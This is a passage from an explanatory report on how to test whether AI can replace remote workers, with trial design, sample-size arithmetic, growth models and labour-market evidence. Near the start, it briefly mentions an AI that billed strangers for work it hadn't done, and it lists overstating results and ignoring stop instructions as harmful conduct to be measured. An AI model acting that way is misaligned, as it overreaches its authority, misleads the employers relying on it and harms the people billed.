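Rotundo and Sackett (2002) asked managers to give overall ratings to imaginary employees who differed in task performance, helpful conduct and harmful conduct. Some managers gave the most weight to task performance, some to harmful conduct, and others gave both a lot of weight. Helpful conduct mattered less. So a benchmark made up entirely of tasks leaves out harmful conduct, which many managers care about at least as much as task performance.

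An AI would do very well on some of the usual measures of harmful conduct, since it doesn't arrive late or steal equipment. It needs to be assessed against a separate list of harmful behaviours, which might include overstating results, acting without permission and ignoring instructions to stop. The AI that billed strangers for work it hadn't done would have done badly on that list.

### How a whole-job trial would work

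The evidence so far comes from separate tasks, from positions with no human for comparison, and from companies describing their own products. A whole-job trial would put an AI in a real position for months and compare it with a person in the same position. Nobody seems to have published one that meets all the conditions below, but each step of such a trial uses methods that employers or researchers already have.

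1. Match the posts. Find 60 vacancies for junior analysts, perhaps across several companies, and pair those with similar duties and workloads. In each pair, toss a coin to decide which post goes to an AI and which to a new hire.
2. Give both the same start, with the same documents, accounts, permissions and introductory calls. If a company has to rewrite a process or build special software for the AI, it records this as an adjustment.
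3. Run the trial for at least six months, so that new hires have time to learn the job and both kinds of worker meet busy periods and unexpected changes.
4. Have managers rate outcomes. Each week they record which work they used as it was, which they sent back and which somebody else had to redo. Every month, at least two people who depend on the worker also rate task performance, helpful conduct and harmful conduct.
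5. Log all human help, including who gave it and for how long. A colleague who quietly corrects the AI's spreadsheet every Friday is doing part of its job.
6. Add up the total cost, including pay or model fees, recruitment, set-up, supervision, help and repairs.

Two raters are better than one because supervisors often disagree. A 1996 review by Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlated at only 0.52. If one manager likes the AI and another doesn't, the trial's result could reflect the managers' opinions more than the AI's work.

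The researchers should also decide in advance what counts as passing. For example, the AI could pass if the share of its work that managers accept is no more than five percentage points below the share for new hires, and it costs no more than they do. Otherwise a supplier could pick whichever result looked best at the end.

Cost comparisons need care because the cheaper worker may also produce less. Suppose that over six months a new hire costs $45,000 and produces 100 pieces of work that the manager accepts, or $450 each. The AI costs $39,000: $6,000 in model fees, $10,000 for set-up, $14,000 for managers' and colleagues' time, and $9,000 for redoing bad work. If the manager accepts 78 pieces, each one costs $500. The AI is cheaper in total but more expensive per accepted piece. In a second year, without the set-up cost, it would be cheaper per piece too.

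Some new hires will resign or prove unable to do the job. The trial should still count their posts, including the weeks when nobody was doing the work, because an employer who hires a person takes that risk. For the same reason, it should count posts where the manager gave up on the AI after a month. If the trial included only the people and AIs that lasted six months, it would compare only the best of each group.

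### How many successes are enough

If the manager wants 95% confidence that the AI gets at least 95% of its work right, 59 pieces of work in a row without a failure are enough. If the true rate were exactly 95% and each piece of work were independent, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 59. An analyst who writes one report a week would take more than a year to produce that many. To show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the manager would need 299 successes in a row.

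The rule is hard on good workers. One who gets 99% of the work right has only a 55% chance of producing 59 pieces without a failure. The manager can make the test fairer by allowing a few failures and looking at more work:

| Failures allowed | Pieces of work needed | Chance that a 99% reliable worker passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

Every row gives the same 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%. The manager has to choose the row before the trial. Starting with 59 and adding more work whenever a failure appears would give a weak worker extra chances to pass.

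The same arithmetic applies to Epoch AI's results. A model that fails 11 tasks out of 11 could still have a true success rate as high as 24% on tasks of that kind.

Comparing an AI with people takes more data than checking it against a fixed rate. Suppose managers accept 90% of the new hires' work and 80% of the AI's. The researchers would need about 200 pieces of work from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

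Even that number assumes that every piece of work is independent, but pieces from the same post are affected by the same conditions, such as how tidy the company's data is and how patient the manager is. With 20 pieces from each post, and a correlation of 0.1 between pieces from the same post, the number needed rises by a factor of 2.9 (1 + 19 × 0.1). The researchers would then need nearly 600 pieces from each group, or about 29 posts, which is why the design above has 30 pairs. Collecting a thousand reports from one furniture company wouldn't help much, because the results would mostly reflect conditions at that company.

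### What stands in the way

A trial of this size would cost about $1 million in wages, assuming 30 junior analysts are paid $70,000 a year for six months. The companies were going to fill those vacancies anyway, though, so the extra cost is mainly the work that goes wrong and the time people spend measuring the results. Ho guesses that GDPval cost millions of dollars, so a trial might cost no more than a large benchmark. But the trial would cover only one kind of job, while GDPval covers 44.

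Companies could reduce the risk by starting with a shadow trial, in which the AI receives the same messages and files as a human analyst but nobody acts on its work. If the AI can't write an acceptable version of the analyst's Monday report, there is no point in giving it the job. But a shadow trial can't show whether warehouse staff would answer the AI's questions, or what the AI would do after its mistake had cost somebody money.

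Time is a more serious problem than money. New models arrive so often that two or three could be replaced during a six-month trial. If researchers keep the original model throughout, they will have a clear result about a model nobody would still buy. If they upgrade it, they won't know which model produced the result. Upgrading makes more sense for an employer, which is buying a service that improves. The researchers could upgrade most posts but keep the old model in a few, to show how much of any improvement came from the upgrades and how much from experience in the job.

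A failed trial goes out of date faster than a successful one. If an AI can do a job, its successor probably can too, though an upgrade occasionally makes something worse. But when an AI fails at a job in March, its successor may be able to do it by September, possibly before the researchers have finished analysing the data.

Blinding, or hiding from judges whose work they are judging, is also difficult. A manager who talks to the analyst every day will know whether it is a person. Some managers will excuse the AI's mistakes because they are excited about it, and others will send back work they would have accepted from a colleague. Outside experts could judge the written work without names. They did this for GDPval, although they sometimes recognised an AI's style. They couldn't judge a meeting or an apology to the sales team this way.

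A few records depend less on opinion than managers' ratings do, such as whether a forecast was right, how many corrections a report needed, and how long other people spent helping. Bias is less of a worry if these records agree with the ratings. If managers dislike an AI whose forecasts are better and whose work needs fewer corrections, the researchers should report both results, since an employer might still decide not to keep it.

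## From replacing remote workers to transformative AI

If the trial succeeded and AI then passed the same test in every other remote job, the furniture company could have as much analysis, design and bookkeeping as it wanted, but it would still need people to build desks and carry them upstairs. Whether the economy changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution would depend largely on how much cheap office work could make up for scarce physical work.

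### How much work people can do remotely

During the pandemic, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman made the best-known estimate of how many US jobs people could do from home. They used O*NET's surveys of working conditions to rule out unsuitable occupations, such as those where most people work outdoors every day. According to Epoch AI, they found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for about 46% of all wages. On average, then, these jobs paid about 45% more than the other jobs.

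Epoch AI counted tasks instead. It had GPT-4o label every task in O*NET, checked a small random sample by hand, and found that people could do 34% of the tasks remotely. But the five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only 13% of occupations, and the top three in only 18%. Epoch AI thinks its results differ from Dingel and Neiman's partly because people accepted lower standards during the pandemic, such as when doctors saw patients by video.

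The gap between 34% of tasks and 13% of occupations matters for a drop-in worker because many remote tasks, like the warehouse supervisor's stock orders, belong to jobs that also need someone on site. An AI that takes over existing jobs couldn't take on the stock orders unless the company split the supervisor's job in two. Epoch AI's economic model assumes that AI does all remote tasks, including these, so it describes a larger change than drop-in remote workers would bring.

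### How far office work can replace physical work

The model treats the economy's output as a combination of remote and on-site work:

Y = A × [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of on-site work, and A is technology. α sets how much weight remote work gets. The exponent ρ is related to the elasticity of substitution, σ, by σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is high, extra remote work can easily make up for a shortage of on-site work, but if it is low, output needs both, and adding more of only one soon stops helping.

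To see what this implies, let α be one third, and measure everything relative to today, so that Y, A, R and N all start at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (1/(3R) + 2/3)

As R grows, 1/(3R) shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 1.5, so even unlimited remote work can't raise output by more than 50%. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes Y = R^(1/3), so ten times as much remote work multiplies output by about 2.15, and output has no upper limit. The table shows how many times larger output becomes, assuming that on-site work stays the same.

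| Remote work multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 | 3.79 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 10 | 126 | 296 |

Epoch AI treats 0.5 as a pessimistic lower limit, yet it says US output could double even then. The extra growth comes from its assumption that about half of the remote workers who lose their jobs to AI move to on-site work. With a remote share of one third, that would increase on-site work by 25% and raise the ceiling from 1.5 to almost 1.9. These workers would have to take jobs such as delivery, or retrain for jobs such as nursing.

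The ceiling on output also depends on the remote share, α. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 1/(1 − α) times current output if nobody changes jobs. With Dingel and Neiman's figure of 46% of wages, output could rise by at most 85%. The maximum increase falls to 15% if α is 13%, the share of occupations whose five main tasks are all remote.

History has examples of both low and high elasticities. Farming became far more productive, but people only need so much food, and agriculture now makes up 1–2% of US output. Powered looms made cloth much cheaper during the industrial revolution, and textiles grew into one of Britain's main industries. If remote work followed farming, its share of the economy would shrink as AI made it plentiful. A hundredfold increase in remote work would cut its share of income from 33% to about 0.5% at an elasticity of 0.5, but raise it to 83% at an elasticity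 of 2.

### Which elasticity is realistic?

Epoch AI considers a high elasticity more likely, mainly because of evidence from the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work, and output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Much of that fall may have been due to millions of people stopping work altogether. A rough fit to the data gives an elasticity of 12.9, though Epoch AI warns against taking the exact number seriously.

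The shift to remote work in 2020 is weak evidence about AI. When a salesperson moves a meeting to a video call, we learn that the meeting could always have been held remotely, but not whether a hundred extra salespeople could replace a delivery driver. Many drivers, nurses and warehouse staff kept going to work in 2020, so the economy never had to do without them.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the remote share may simply be larger than it looks, but says the distinction hardly matters because automation would have a very large effect either way. The size of that effect, however, depends a good deal on the remote share. At an elasticity of 0.5, with nobody changing jobs, a remote share of one half would allow output to double, while a tenfold increase would need a share of 90%.

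Its other evidence concerns educated and less educated workers. One review collected 682 estimates of the elasticity between them from 72 studies. Most were between 1 and 3, but the true value may be nearer 4 because journals seem to have favoured low estimates. However, unlike a drop-in remote worker, a graduate can do physical work if necessary. The studies also cover fairly modest changes in the mix of workers, so they can't show what would happen if one group became a hundred times larger.

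The elasticity probably falls as remote work becomes more plentiful. The furniture company's first extra analysts might find out which desks to stop making and how to load the vans better, but the thousandth would have little left to improve. On the other hand, if games, films and legal advice became almost free while desks stayed expensive, customers might spend more of their time and money on things that need little physical work. Both effects could be large, and neither has happened on this scale before.

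### When output pays for more AI

Epoch AI's formula describes a one-time jump in output. For growth to stay faster, something must keep raising output after AI has taken over the remote jobs. New capital (buildings, machines and computers) and faster research could each do this, but the formula leaves out both.

Leaving out capital could make the model's answer too high at first and too low later. Suppose capital earns a third of all income. If AI raised the total amount of work by 50%, output would initially rise by only about 31% (1.5^(2/3) = 1.31), because the same buildings and machines would have to support more work. The increase would reach 50% once companies had built enough new ones. Some of the new machines might be robots, and if they added as much on-site work as people do today, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would double from 1.5 to 3.

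Research could have a larger effect over time. If AI researchers raised productivity growth from 1% to 4% a year, output after 20 years would be about 80% higher than it would otherwise be, and the gap would still be widening.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model that includes some of this feedback. It has three parts, each of which feeds the next:

1. Investment buys chips and data centres, and pays for research into better hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently AI uses it.
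2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and lets more AI workers do each of those tasks.
3. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output goes back into investment.

GATE also includes realistic constraints that slow growth. Building new capacity costs more the faster it is done, so investors can't turn a year of high profits into a hundred new chip factories the next year. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, and can choose whether people who lose their jobs to AI all move to other tasks or all stop working. They can also make investors uncertain about how much computing each stage of automation will need, which may lead them to invest less.

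GATE still can't predict what would happen when AI reached the drop-in threshold. It doesn't distinguish physical tasks from mental ones, so it has no point at which AI can do all the remote work and none of the on-site work. It also leaves out productivity growth that doesn't come from AI hardware and software, so an AI that discovered a better battery would add to growth in the model only through the tasks it took over. Finally, it assumes that a single planner chooses investment to benefit consumers as much as possible over time, whereas real companies may invest more slowly or rush to beat each other.

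### Explosive growth or bottlenecks

People who expect explosive growth think this feedback will be strong. In most economic models, the number of people limits growth, because a company that keeps buying machines for the same staff gets less from each new machine. If computers can do the work too, companies can add workers by building more computers. Suppose the equipment for one AI worker costs $20,000 and earns $10,000 a year after running costs. If owners reinvested half of those earnings, the AI workforce would grow by 25% a year.

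This works only if extra AI workers stay valuable. In the substitution model with a remote share of one third, a tenfold increase in remote work lowers the value of an additional remote worker to 54% of today's level if the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, the value falls to 2%, so the $10,000 becomes about $200, and nobody would pay $20,000 for the equipment. Economists who expect bottlenecks think something will stay scarce and reduce the value of extra AI workers in this way, whether physical work, energy, permits or people's willingness to change how they work.

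Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) review the range of opinion in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. At the optimistic end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds in 2024 that growth would become explosive by 2100, if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Daron Acemoglu estimated about 0.07.

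These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Acemoglu estimated the effect of realistic near-term adoption, and thought most of the tasks AI could affect were low in value or could not yet be automated reliably. Aghion and Bunel started from estimates of what GPT-4 could do with extra software. Neither figure is a forecast of what would happen once AI could hold every remote job, so Erdil and Besiroglu could be right about the long run even if Acemoglu's near-term estimate is correct.

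Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking everyone about the same future. They surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. One of their scenarios, "rapid" progress by 2030, goes well beyond a drop-in remote worker. In it, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario also requires AI to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

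Even in that future, experts expected US output to grow by only about 4% a year, and economists expected 3.5%. The median forecast without any assumption about AI progress was 2.5%, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2% for the next several years. Under rapid progress, experts expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Dingel and Neiman's 37% would be roughly 55 million jobs today.

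Growth of 4% would be high but not unprecedented, since the US economy grew about that fast after the Second World War. It is far below the 30% a year that some people require for transformative AI, but it might just meet the definition that requires productivity growth of at least three times its historical average. If productivity now contributes one percentage point of 2% growth, and everything else kept contributing the other point, 4% growth would mean productivity was growing by 3%.

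The economists gave several reasons for expecting AI to progress without much change in growth, including slow adoption, an ageing population and the gradual effects of earlier technologies. These are good reasons to doubt a sudden jump in growth, but they apply less well to AI that can do almost any job, because no earlier technology could replace workers in general. The respondents seem to have recognised this, as their forecasts for the rapid scenario covered a much wider range.

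Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the long-run results comes mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon it will arrive. Even a perfect test for drop-in remote workers would therefore leave most of the disagreement about transformation unresolved.

### Transformation before the threshold

AI could also transform the economy before it can hold most remote jobs. The route that forecasters discuss most is automated AI research. For this, an AI company needs systems that are very good at a few kinds of work, such as writing code and running experiments, even if they are bad at handling an angry customer. The company can also rearrange its work around these systems, so they don't have to be drop-in workers even there. If they speed up research enough, their successors might learn the other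 jobs or help design robots.

Bottlenecks apply here too. Suppose AI does a share f of the research work s times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed. If the steps have to follow one another, research as a whole goes

1 / (f/s + 1 − f)

times as fast. This is the substitution formula at an elasticity of 0.5, with AI's share of the research in place of the remote share. If AI does 80% of the work a hundred times as fast, research goes 4.8 times as fast. At 99%, it goes about 50 times as fast. The last few percent of tasks, which may hardly matter for deciding whether AI is powerful, could matter a great deal for how quickly it improves.

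Some of the remaining steps may depend on computing hardware rather than human work. An automated researcher can propose a thousand experiments in a morning, but the company still needs enough chips to run them. Better software could reduce the computing each experiment needs, which is one reason GATE models software research separately from hardware. Chips aren't the only limit, though, since the models in Epoch AI's test of automated research had plenty of computing time and still fell far short of the human method.

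AI could also become transformative more slowly, without a breakthrough in AI research. Thousands of firms could raise their output by redesigning their work around AI that can't serve as a drop-in replacement for a remote worker, as factories once redesigned theirs around electric motors.

### Why the effects could come late

The opposite order is just as possible, with AI passing the test years before growth changes. One reason is the computing power needed to expand remote work. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 148 million US jobs. If a third of that work is remote, doubling the amount of remote work would take enough computers to run the equivalent of about 49 million full-time workers, and a hundredfold increase would take enough for nearly 5 billion. Epoch AI's largest scenarios involve tens of billions.

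If a shortage of chips meant that AI could only double the amount of remote work, output would rise by 20% at the lowest elasticity and 33% at the highest, as the first row of the table shows. The elasticity therefore hardly matters until AI workers greatly outnumber people. A shortage would also keep the price of AI workers high. If ten million employers wanted an AI analyst and there were only enough chips for a million, the price could rise almost to a human salary, even if each analyst cost very little to run.

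Adoption also takes time. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 said they used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. That is fast for a new technology, but a firm can answer yes even if only one person uses a chatbot to draft emails. Handing whole jobs to AI involves contracts, permissions and a decision about who is responsible for mistakes.

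The speed of adoption determines whether a large gain counts as transformative. A 50% increase in output spread over ten years adds about 4 percentage points a year to growth, which would be remarkable. Spread over 30 years, the same increase adds about 1.4 points a year, and economists might disagree for much of that time about whether AI was responsible.

### What freelance markets show

A good test is hard to build, so an alternative is to watch what buyers do. If AI can replace remote workers, clients should stop hiring them, starting where hiring is easiest to stop. Hui and Reshef chose to study freelancers because, as Hui explains in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), freelance marketplaces have little friction, so the effects of a new technology should appear there sooner than among permanent staff.

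Demand for some freelance work fell soon after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports on a study of 1.4 million job postings from July 2021 to July 2023. After the launch, demand for work that seemed easy to automate fell by 21% on average compared with manual-intensive work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites another study in which demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills that complement AI, such as building chatbots, stayed steady or rose.

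These falls came long before AI could replace freelancers in general. Two years after that study ended, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which leaves out content writing. Using the 21% as a measure of what AI could do would have greatly overestimated its abilities outside a few kinds of work.

The newest figures, from a study of freelance demand that OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, are harder to interpret. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that AI-related postings had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, and freelancers on hourly AI-related contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients therefore seem to have bought bigger projects while paying little more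 per hour.

The projects may be bigger because AI has made more ambitious work worthwhile, or because clients who ask for AI already had more complicated needs. The comparison can't separate these explanations. It also leaves out the jobs that clients never posted because they asked ChatGPT to do them, which are the jobs that matter most for measuring replacement.

A marketplace's total sales can hide the same change. Upwork (2026) reported $914 million of services in its third quarter and described a shift towards more valuable and complex work. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 jobs worth $100 each and 100 worth $1,000 each. If AI does half of the small jobs and clients post 50 more large ones, total sales stay at $200,000, although freelancers have lost nearly half of their original jobs.

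### Cheaper freelancers with AI

Clients may also change whom they hire. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found such a change on Upwork, using data on 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang's model predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win in a quarter from their hourly rate and "human capital", which included skills, education, past jobs and clients' reviews. They then calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions, and compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in jobs more and less exposed to AI.

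In the most exposed jobs, human capital became about 7.8% less important than it would have been in a job with no exposure. Price became about 1.1% more important. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and the advantage of a strong profile shrank. The effects were largest near the end of the period. Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as commoditization, meaning that if AI makes everyone's work more alike, clients have less reason to pay for a strong record.

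The results fit that explanation, but they are better evidence that AI helps people than that it replaces them. A client who hires a cheap copywriter with ChatGPT still hires a copywriter. The study would also miss much of any replacement, because it includes only people whose profiles were still on Upwork in March 2026. A translator who closed their account for lack of work isn't in the data. The researchers also had to use each freelancer's 2026 rate and most of their 2026 profile in place of what clients saw in 2021, although rates appear to have changed little.

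### What employment data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) looked for similar changes among employees, using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks to particular firms. The junior analyst in the furniture company belongs to this group. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

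The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) extends the data to April 2026. Since ChatGPT's launch, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. For workers of all ages, it has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Young workers' employment did worse in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, but showed no clear link with how much people use AI as a collaborator, which is some evidence that AI is replacing workers.

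Other researchers dispute the cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a worker's firm encouraged AI use. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain a similar decline in junior hiring. Jobs that people can do from home are often the most exposed to AI, and managers may be reluctant to train a beginner they rarely meet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result holds when they exclude jobs that people can do remotely, so remote work probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

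The Stanford lab also tracks 12 indicators of whether the US economy is being transformed. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two strong evidence. One of the two with strong evidence is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which should approach 100% if machines replace labour. But that share was rising long before ChatGPT. Total factor productivity growth, which is closer to what most definitions of transformative AI require, showed no break from recent levels.

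### Why these data can't replace a test

Employment depends on how much people want to buy as well as on what AI can do. Suppose AI lets each analyst write twice as many reports, and the price of a report halves. If companies respond by ordering three times as many reports, they need 50% more analysts. If they order only one and a half times as many, they need 25% fewer. The AI is the same in both cases, but someone looking only at employment would infer that it helps analysts in the first case and replaces them in the second.

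OpenAI makes a similar point about jobs that AI could mostly do, and the Stanford lab acknowledges that its exposure measures don't account for how demand responds to lower prices. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses a model and data from 41 countries to try to separate two effects of a firm adopting AI. The whole firm becomes more productive, which increases its demand for workers, and the work that each type of worker has to do changes. Separating these effects should help explain why employment has changed, although the analysis can only cover AI that firms have already adopted.

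Market data also arrive late. The OpenAI and Upwork figures for prices and hours, published in November, stop in April. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was still below 10% in April, and by the end of July it was 15.8%. The data lag further when managers have signed contracts or don't want to dismiss anyone. Sometimes the data may instead change before AI can do the work, because a manager who expects AI to do an analyst's job next year might stop hiring analysts now.

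Spending records could come closer to showing replacement. *Payrolls to Prompts* uses data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, to examine whether firms replace freelancers with AI. If a firm spends less on freelance writers in the same months that it spends more on AI, replacement is a reasonable guess, though the firm may have needed less writing anyway.

Some replacement won't show up in a firm's records. The Stanford lab follows only firms that stayed in its sample for all five years, so that firms opening and closing don't distort the trends. A new furniture company that uses AI from its first day and never employs an analyst wouldn't appear in that sample.
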